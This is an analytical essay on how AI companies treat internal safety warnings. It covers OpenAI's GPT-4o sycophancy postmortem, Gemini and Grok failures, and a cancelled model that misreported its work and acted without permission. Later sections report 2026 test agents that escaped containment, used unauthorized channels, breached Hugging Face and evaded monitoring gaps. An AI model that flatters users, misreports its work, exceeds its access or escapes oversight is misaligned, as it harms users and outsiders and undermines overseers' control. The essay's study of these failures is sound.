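Finally, a company can replace the reviewer with self-assessment by the product team. Nobody outside the team then proposes safeguards that the company would have to refuse. Safeguards against unusual harms probably suffer most, because somebody has to imagine the harm first. A questionnaire can remind a team to set an age limit, but it is less likely to cover a chatbot that keeps sending cheerful messages to a user in hospital. Self-assessment also leaves less evidence, because a team will seldom put objections to its own product in writing. Stepanov's memo and Sinha's email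 exist because people whose job was to object did so in writing.

Narrow safeguards survived better than broad ones in these cases. Facebook reduced the boost for civic and health posts but not for all posts, Meta's enforcement team proposed to address a tenth of the scam account problem, and Google released Bard with a notice instead of delaying it. Narrowing a safeguard is sometimes good design, since false health advice can do more damage than false celebrity gossip. But in the case of the scam accounts, staff predicted that the advertisers would move to accounts Meta had left open, and wrote that "it's likely the revenue will return."

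### Who chose these documents

Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied the Facebook documents because they alarmed her. Gizmodo, which published some of them, called them "unfiltered, if fragmented". Much of the later material on Meta also passed through one journalist, Horwitz, who co-wrote the 2021 article on the news feed and wrote or co-wrote the Reuters stories on advertising and chatbots. He reports carefully and includes Meta's objections, but people with a grievance against Meta know to contact him.

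Both sides in a lawsuit influence which internal records become public. *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit* reports that New Mexico accused Meta of failing to hand over all its internal chatbot records, while Meta argued that they were irrelevant and outside the court's order. The state then chose which of the records it had obtained to quote. The state's own wording can also spread more widely than the documents. For example, the phrase "historical reluctance" in the headline of Ortutay (2024), *Meta's 'historical reluctance' to protect children on Instagram laid bare*, comes from the state's complaint.

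Companies respond with figures they have selected themselves. In 2021, Facebook said it had invested $13 billion in safety and had more than 40,000 people working on it (Fortune, 2021). Those figures measure effort, and a company can spend heavily on safety while refusing the one change that would reduce use. The 58% fall in reports of scam ads is closer to a measure of results, but it may also reflect users giving up on reporting. In 2023, Meta estimated that it had ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

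The way these documents were selected weakens some conclusions more than others. One authentic rulebook is enough to prove that Meta had the rule, and Stone's use of the New Mexico emails to defend Zuckerberg suggests that the emails aren't purely one-sided. But the documents can't be used to rank the three companies. A whistleblower copied Meta's files in bulk, and an attorney general could demand its emails. The reports about Google and Microsoft rely more on what employees told journalists in 2023, so a shortage of damaging documents doesn't prove that either company treated its safety staff better than Meta did.

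## What companies admit after failed launches

Unlike leaked memos and court exhibits, postmortems contain only what the company chose to publish, so an admission of a bad decision is fairly strong evidence. One of the most detailed postmortems from an AI company covers OpenAI's update of April 25, 2025, which made GPT-4o flatter users.

### Four checks before the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) describes how the company approves a new version of ChatGPT. GPT-4o, then the default model, had received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in a year. For each major update, engineers test many small training changes separately, combine them into one model and put that model through four checks.

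| Check | What it covers | Could it block a launch? | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Not by itself | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced model designers talk with the model and judge how it behaves | Not by itself | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether a malicious user can get harmful help, plus answers about subjects like suicide and health | Yes | Passed |
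| Small A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Not by itself | Users liked it |

The OpenAI evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested for deliberate misuse of the chatbot. The April update was dangerous to people who used it normally, because it validated their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI also tested for some kinds of bad behavior by the model itself, such as inventing facts or deceiving users, but it had used those tests more to track progress than to stop launches.

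None of the four checks included a test for sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already prohibited sycophancy, and some OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but this work had not become part of the launch process. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

### How thumbs-up ratings changed the model

In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", including ones for correctness, safety and helpfulness. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had limited sycophancy.

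A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. The primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal based on ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total score, the honest answer wins:

honest: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74

flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

If user ratings make up 40% of the score, the honest answer gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training rewards flattery. This happens whenever ratings make up more than a third of the score. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight to user ratings would therefore look harmless when tested separately, but together they would make training reward flattery. This fits OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

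The newsletter article *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) argued that training tends to exploit whichever signal is easiest to raise. It also quoted the AI researcher John Schulman, who thought sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the question and rates the answer. Thumbs-up ratings come from the same users who wrote the questions.

OpenAI also trained on users' approval through a method that employees called "local user preference optimization", which Schechner, Jin and Hagey described in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (December 2025). According to a passage reproduced on ziyunli's website, ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on such signals hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning,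 but users still preferred them, so popularity was a poor guide to whether the model had become more capable.

### The decision to launch and the rollback

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and mentioned neither a disputed decision nor any objection. In its May 2 postmortem, later the same week, OpenAI said it had to decide whether to withhold the update because testers were uneasy, even though evaluations and A/B tests looked good. It launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", which it now called "the wrong call".

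Lambert thought the mistake was understandable. He estimated that OpenAI checks perhaps hundreds of signals before a release, and nearly all of them looked good. Testers often find models a little odd, and researchers are trained to trust what they can measure. This defense depends on how often OpenAI's testers feel uneasy about a model, which the company has not published. If they have doubts about half the candidates, overruling them in April was routine and perhaps reasonable, but if they seldom complain, OpenAI should have given their complaint much more weight.

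OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday, they began restoring an earlier version of the model, and the process took about 24 hours.

The company then promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" and A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

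### What employees told The New York Times

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for an article published in November 2025. Some spoke with the company's approval, while others withheld their names because they feared losing their jobs. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported that engineers had built many versions of the April update and A/B tested the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

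Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then ran the vibe check. One member said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

The two accounts agree that OpenAI followed good numbers despite testers' doubts, and that it had no finished test for sycophancy. They also agree that the training gave too much weight to users' approval.

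OpenAI's account and the Times's differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if staff used the word among themselves but not in their formal feedback. OpenAI did acknowledge that it had discussed the risk "for a while". The employees may also remember a vague worry as more precise than it was because it proved right. The Slack messages would settle the question, but neither OpenAI nor the Times published them.

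The accounts also give different impressions of what the A/B test measured. OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among its metrics but explained the launch by saying that users liked the model. The Times reported that the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. People return to chatbots that flatter them as well as ones that help them, so a high return rate is ambiguous. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and looks at return rates because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

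Writing six months before the Times article, Lambert doubted that OpenAI had wanted to hook users. People who train model behavior at several companies had told him that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". This conflicts with the later reporting less than it seems to, because choosing between versions by their return rate can hook users without anyone intending it.

The most important difference concerns the rollback. OpenAI told users that they now had an earlier version "with more balanced responses". According to the Times, this was a late March update called GG, which was also sycophantic. Altman, the chief executive, had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune on April 29 that the problem seemed to come from a series of updates. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost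 the March improvements in math, science and coding. The rollback was therefore a weakened safeguard, since it removed the worst version but left hundreds of millions of people with one that Altman himself considered too flattering. The postmortem doesn't mention this trade-off.

OpenAI also said it had not seen people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice as much a year earlier. But its staff had known about the underlying danger since at least 2020, when employees argued over Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to offer chatbot friends, after users became emotionally dependent on them. In the fall of 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 ChatGPT users. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that the chatbot harmed them, since unhappy people may use it more, but it was a reason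 not to treat more frequent use as a sign of a better product.

### After the rollback

Some of the promised safeguards arrived over the following months. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, a new default model that flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. By OpenAI's own measure, an October 3 update made with help from more than 170 mental health experts reduced undesirable answers to people in distress by 65–80% (*Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*, 2025). With this update, OpenAI also created a test for answers that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence.

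Then growth became urgent again. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October and told employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. He wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the announcement.

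A growth target gives product teams a reason to object to any change that makes ChatGPT less appealing. It doesn't prove that OpenAI removed a safeguard, and the company could have met this one by making the chatbot faster. In December, Altman followed with a "code red" memo and asked for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, whose writer took this to mean more engagement even if it led to more flattery. That reading may be unfair, because Altman also asked for better reliability and faster responses in the same memo, as eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* (2025) reported, and companies can use ratings carefully. Still, OpenAI was looking for ways to get more out of user signals seven months after it had blamed one for the failure.

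### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of the model's behavior. Zeff reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks alone, but it was less consistently honest about what it had and hadn't done and more likely to proceed without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

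This is good evidence that the promise of May 2025 had some effect. OpenAI had listed deception among the behaviors that would block a launch, and it gave up a more capable model weeks before the planned release. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly and acknowledged a trade-off, since a model that asks permission too often or stops at the first obstacle seems lazy to users.

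The case was easier than the one in 2025, though. GPT-6.1 Astra did poorly on tests of its alignment, meaning how well it does what people want, so nobody had to overrule good test results on a tester's hunch. Its faults would also have annoyed paying customers. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, called it a faulty product and noted that AI agents had already done things like delete a researcher's entire inbox without permission. HH's fault, by contrast, made people use it more. OpenAI has not announced cancelling a model that users liked and that passed its tests, which is the situation the promise about "qualitative signals" was meant for.

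OpenAI also did not publish beforehand how much dishonesty would stop a release, so outsiders can't tell whether it applied the same standard to GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2. It published the system card for GPT-6.2 on November 17, seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the company's safety overview, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had cancelled the earlier model. The new fault may have been much milder, and OpenAI did disclose it.

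OpenAI's system cards show which behaviors it reports on. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and the card for a smaller October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), both have a section called "Blocker Deception". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from early September, has sections on deception in coding and with a broken search tool, but none with that name. OpenAI seems to have expanded what it publishes about dishonest reporting around the time of the cancellation, unless it only renamed a test. The September card's chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment have no section named after sycophancy. OpenAI may well test for sycophancy under another heading or without publishing the results, but readers can't easily check on the behavior that led to the original promise.

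### Google on Gemini and xAI on Grok

Google's Gemini chatbot began making pictures of people in February 2024, and users soon found that it drew Black and Asian soldiers when they asked for German soldiers of 1943. It also refused some harmless requests. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people, and Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the failure on the company's blog that same month. He wrote that engineers had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense, and that the model had become more cautious than they intended.

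Both causes are technical. Raghavan signed the apology, but he didn't say who had approved the feature, what tests it had passed or whether anyone had objected. It's possible that nobody objected. The tuning was itself a safeguard, meant to stop the model from drawing only white people, so the launch may have failed because a safeguard was badly designed, not because a manager rejected one. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said a few days later that the main problem was a lack of thorough testing. His admission was more useful than the official one because insufficient testing usually results from a decision about time or staff. Google restored pictures of people for some paying users about six months later.

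Lambert thought the backlash would have been milder if Google had first published how it wanted Gemini to behave. Outsiders could then have told a mistake from a policy. OpenAI had that advantage in 2025 because its Model Spec already prohibited flattery. But the prohibition also made it harder to explain why no launch test covered flattery.

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in replies to users on X. Four days later, xAI apologized and blamed an update to the software that feeds Grok instructions, not the language model itself. The update had restored old instructions for 16 hours. In the instructions xAI quoted, Grok was told not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its reply engaging. When users posted extremist views, Grok expressed similar ones.

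xAI published the exact words it blamed for the failure, which few companies do, and this lets outsiders judge whether its explanation is plausible. But it did not identify who wrote the instructions, who approved the update or what tests it went through. This matters because xAI had blamed an episode in May on an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions and promised that employees would no longer be able to change them without review. Readers of the July apology can't tell whether the reviewers missed the update, approved it or never saw it. A few days before the failure, xAI had also added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It removed that line on July 8, but its explanation focused on the old instructions.

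The table compares what these accounts admit. The last row is a cancelled launch, so the objection there succeeded.

| Account | Decision | Decider | Objection | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first statement on GPT-4o | Not mentioned | Not named | Not mentioned | Too much focus on short-term feedback |
| OpenAI's postmortem of May 2 | Launched despite doubts | "We" | Testers thought the model felt off | Combined training changes and a missing test |
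| Google on Gemini | Not mentioned | Not named | Not mentioned | Poor tuning and too much caution |
| xAI on Grok | Not mentioned | Not named | Not mentioned | An update that restored old instructions |
| OpenAI on GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled the release | Not named; Jain explained it | Researchers' concerns, upheld | More deception and acting without permission |

### Why deciders and objections go missing

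None of these accounts names the person who decided to launch. Software companies often write "blameless" postmortems for a good reason, since engineers report mistakes more openly when they don't expect punishment. But a company can protect a junior engineer and still disclose that, say, the head of a product approved a launch over a particular team's objections. Readers would then know whether the safety staff had a veto, could only advise, or never heard about the launch.

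A less respectable reason is that an overruled objection can help plaintiffs by showing that the company was warned. A technical cause is safer to admit, and engineers can fix it. xAI could remove the old code after Grok's posts, but a company can't as easily announce a fix for a habit of trusting return rates more than testers.

Postmortems also tend to leave out how many people a failure harmed. OpenAI gave no estimate for the April update. After GPT-5's release, its staff analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms. OpenAI published no similar figure for HH or GG, so nobody outside the company can compare the versions.

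The promises at the end of a postmortem are also hard to check. In July 2025, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, written by four former US government technologists, pointed out that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification. The technologists also asked who had authorized the release and what score an update needed to pass. The Times later reported much of the missing history, but it did not name the person who approved the launch either.

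## Ignored warnings and later fixes in OpenAI's model testing in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI had a more serious failure than the flattering update its users had encountered, this time while testing models on its own computers before release. It rejected a safeguard, then made it compulsory some months later, after its models had attacked another company. Employees' emails, OpenAI's reports and an outside investigation cover many of the same events.

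### Two emails about monitoring

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during capability tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) described the messages, which its reporters had seen, and said they were sent months before the models broke out of their test environments. In Business Standard's reprint of the article, the employees said that OpenAI added no security protocols in response.

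The same article reported that outside researchers had found security flaws at OpenAI and the company at first disregarded them. According to an AI-generated summary published with the article in The Straits Times, OpenAI replied that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems. The reply seems to address the flaws more than the emails. Without the full emails, outsiders can't judge how specific the warning was.

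OpenAI's investigation later supported the employees on the main point. The company already had monitors that read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works, and flag signs of misbehavior. OpenAI used them mostly on what it considered its riskiest work, which was major training runs and the coding agents its staff used. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors did not run on the tests that went wrong. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack succeeded. This estimate may be a little generous, because OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

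OpenAI had a good reason to leave some protections off, because testers can't learn the most a model can do in a cyberattack unless they remove the safeguards that make it refuse. OpenAI (2026) said in July that it had removed them deliberately and had tested the isolated environment beforehand. The missing protections made a big difference. In a later experiment, ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software made a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same kind of test. But a monitor only watches and raises an alarm, and doesn't make the model less capable, so the need for a realistic test doesn't explain why OpenAI left it out.

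The schedule is the only explanation the executives are known to have given, and it only partly fits, because the model that led the attack was a research model OpenAI never planned to release. Presumably the deadline applied to other models and the hurry affected the whole testing program.

### Warnings from May to July

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, using an unauthorized channel for messages between agents. The team also saw agents access the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the on-call staff investigated and decided the test could continue.

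By July 4, the agents were so active that an internal service broke down. The security team opened an incident, repaired the service and removed some of the access the agents had gained. Testing then resumed. The people leading the response did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May.

Between July 11 and 13, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts at four other services without permission. OpenAI said its own customers' data was not affected.

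Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20, and it said so publicly a day later.

These warnings failed for different reasons. The team's May observations didn't reach the people who needed them. The June alert reached someone who could act, but the on-call staff misjudged it. In July, the security team fixed the service without understanding the behavior that had broken it. Security staff handle many false alarms, so each decision may have looked ordinary at the time. No executive had to refuse anything at this stage, but the earlier refusal still mattered because a monitor reading the agents' reasoning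 could have connected the signals that teams were seeing separately.

### The August and September pauses

As soon as OpenAI discovered its role, it stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This is the highest level in the company's safety framework and covers models that can carry out serious attacks on well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI stopped any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

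Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader pause in reinforcement learning, the training stage where a model learns by trial and error. A second pause followed in September.

| | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models |
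| Reason OpenAI gave | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results | A research model reached the live internet on September 20 |
| Who ordered it | Not named | Not named |
| On whose advice | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| What it delayed | Parts of Astra's development and release, and other research | No named product; the affected model will not resume training |
| What ended it | Stronger isolation, attacks by testers and wider monitoring | A fix, further attacks by testers and offline environments |

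In both cases, OpenAI set the conditions for resuming and judged whether it had met them. The board's safety committee, which can halt a release, received regular briefings starting in July on the new controls. OpenAI said it would discuss its findings with the committee and its internal advisory group after the review. This suggests that management acted before consulting them, although the committee could have pressed for a pause during a briefing.

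The August pause was also only partial. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and OpenAI moved its safety research into the more secure environments first. But its largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) noted that the company had given no date for restarting it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* then confirmed the Critical rating and said the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release by weeks. Astra reached customers in early September.

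In September, just after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, a research model got onto the live internet from a training environment that was supposed to keep it offline. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

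OpenAI had prepared a safety case for this work, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk was acceptable. The safety case, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The model was able to reach the internet, and monitoring detected the problem, but that didn't stop the run.

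Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to October 1, after an 11-day pause, which puts the start on September 20. OpenAI reported that it stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest, so the wider pause may have begun later. The public heard about the pause on about September 25.

### Which failures the new rules address

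OpenAI collected the fixes in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18. It now trains its most capable models without live internet access. If monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also uses safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

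The 35-second halt directly addresses the two and a half hours in September. It wouldn't shorten the 18 minutes before a person acknowledged the alert, and it would have changed nothing on June 27, when staff saw an alert and chose not to stop the test.

A rule from August addresses the June failure more directly. When the most severe kind of alert arrives, OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Teams that are unsure should therefore pause, whereas the June test continued by default. It isn't clear whether the June alert would have been severe enough to trigger the rule. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

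The August rule closest to the employees' emails requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face incident. Under this rule, the two employees could have pointed to a violation instead of having to persuade executives that monitoring was worth a delay. The rule would help them much less if the same executives can grant exceptions when a release is late.

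OpenAI adopted monitoring during tests only after harm had occurred. The company kept this safeguard even though it uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

### Why OpenAI changed its mind

Staff pressure alone was not enough, since the emails had failed. The employees may still have influenced which fix OpenAI chose, because it later required much of what they had asked for. The Times published its article on September 29, too late to have caused either pause.

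The risk threshold explains the restrictions on Astra well, but it explains OpenAI's other measures less well. OpenAI's framework required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is good evidence that a rule written in advance can delay a valuable product. But OpenAI had restricted its research runs in July, more than two weeks before it reached this conclusion about Astra. The monitoring rule also covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated one level below Critical. OpenAI attributed the September pause to a failure of containment, not a new level of capability.

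Government inquiries came too late to explain much of OpenAI's August response, but they may have influenced the November rules. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in the week after it announced the pause. A Senate investigation was under way by late September, and European regulators began asking questions in the autumn. OpenAI had less reason to fear the White House. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

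Publicity is harder to rule out as a cause of the September pause, which OpenAI announced only hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. The disclosures could have prompted the wider pause if OpenAI decided on it just before the announcement, but not if it really began on September 20. In either case, the affected run had already stopped by the time of the announcement.

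The incidents best explain OpenAI's fixes. The company stopped risky work soon after discovering each incident, and the fixes closely match what had failed. OpenAI disputes part of this, saying in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the August measures were not simply a reaction to the breach but part of a broader tightening as models grew more capable. That explanation is fair for the Astra restrictions but less convincing for monitoring during tests, which employees had asked for months earlier.

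An incident wasn't always enough to make OpenAI stop testing, though. It continued after agents reached the internet without permission in May. By July 20, they had broken into another company's systems, and that company had disclosed the breach publicly. The harm to an outsider and the publicity came so close together that it's hard to tell which mattered more.

A harmful incident that stayed private would help separate the two. The nearest example is from June, when an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website with Medicare statistics. OpenAI didn't tell the authorities until September, and it didn't cite the incident as a reason for either pause. However, the company may not have discovered the breach until long after it happened.

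### What outsiders have checked

OpenAI asked two independent organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behavior. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), their researchers worked at OpenAI for six days and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. This let them check much of what happened during the attack without relying on OpenAI's summary. METR said the access set "an excellent precedent" for such investigations.

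But OpenAI limited their work to events between July 7 and 13, which left out the employees' emails, the observation in May and the decision on June 27 to let the test continue. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its account of the intrusions, but that check doesn't explain why executives turned down a request for more monitoring. The public has to rely on OpenAI and the Times's sources for information about those decisions.

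The fixes are also hard to check from outside. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new containment, and lists weaknesses they found. This method is sensible because AI agents caused the original incidents, and publishing the weaknesses makes the account more credible. But OpenAI designed the tests, decided when the results were good enough to resume training, and supplied the 35-second figure.

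The four outside assessors that OpenAI let in from November (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) could most usefully check whether the monitors keep running when a release is behind schedule. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has since said that its decision to pause training and testing put it at a competitive disadvantage. It has proposed that all leading developers follow the same rules. Without such an agreement, its executives will face the same pressure to release on time that they cited to the two employees.

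## Accounts from employees who resigned, were dismissed or testified

The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring have stayed anonymous. Other employees of AI companies have criticized their employers under their own names, usually after leaving. They tend to describe things they saw at work and then draw conclusions about where the company is heading. Only the observations depend on having been there, so it helps to separate them from the conclusions.

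### David Robinson's case against trial and error

In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson led the drafting of its current *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. On September 10, 2026, he was still advertising for an editor to work on safety transparency. He resigned less than a month later, and The Atlantic published his reasons on October 3.

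Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a product, watches what goes wrong and improves the safeguards. He argued that this method guarantees occasional failures, and that these failures get bigger as the models become more capable.

An invented example shows why better safeguards may not be enough. If each of 12 launches has a 2% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22%. Suppose good safety work then halves the risk per launch, but more capable models make each failure ten times as damaging. The expected damage per launch is then five times higher.

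Robinson's first-hand account was mostly about how people worked. He said staff were so rushed that they rarely had a chance to consider major changes. To his knowledge, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe, running a nuclear reactor or protecting the financial system from collapse. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He later told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

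Robinson cited failures that were already public, including the attack on Hugging Face and the September training run that continued for two and a half hours after an alert. News coverage of the essay does not mention any safeguard he recommended that an executive refused, or any launch he tried to delay. His account is therefore better evidence of the pace at OpenAI than of what happened to any particular recommendation.

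OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Robinson disputes that last claim, and OpenAI did not address his complaint that launches leave too little time for care in the rest of its reply.

### Nuclear plants, aircraft and AI

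Robinson wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with slow planning and enough layers of backup that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He wrote that AI companies don't know how to do this, but other people do.

This is good advice for containing a model before release, as OpenAI's failed automatic shutdown in September showed. If one shutdown system fails once in 100 emergencies, two independent ones both fail only once in 10,000. The gain disappears if both depend on the same faulty software, so the second should work differently from the first. A second system also takes nothing away from users, so product managers have little reason to oppose it.

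The comparison with nuclear reactors is weaker for the model's own behavior. Nuclear engineers understand how a reactor overheats and can measure its temperature, but AI developers can't yet reliably measure whether a model will behave well when nobody is watching, because it may recognize a test and act differently outside it. Robinson acknowledged this problem and wanted companies to develop the science to solve it before they build markedly more capable systems. This asks much more of a company than adding a second off switch, because nobody knows how long the science would take and the company would have to postpone its main products in the meantime.

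The aviation industry also learned much of what it knows about safety from accidents. In response to the essay, Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor and OpenAI researcher, compared AI's last few years to going from the Wright brothers to carrying billions of passengers. He said the aviation industry learned its lessons through heavy losses but had time to absorb them, and AI developers don't. His point supports Robinson's worry about speed, but it also means aviation isn't an example of a technology that avoided trial and error.

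Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thought the company's practice of iterative deployment might have made sense in the days of GPT-3 but no longer did. The popular X poster known as roon replied that it had been a huge success. There is a serious argument for roon's view. Millions of users try things that testers never imagine, and frequent small releases reveal problems while models are still fairly weak. A company that waited several years would release a much stronger model with much less experience. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users fits this argument, since the company recognized the problem within days of release.

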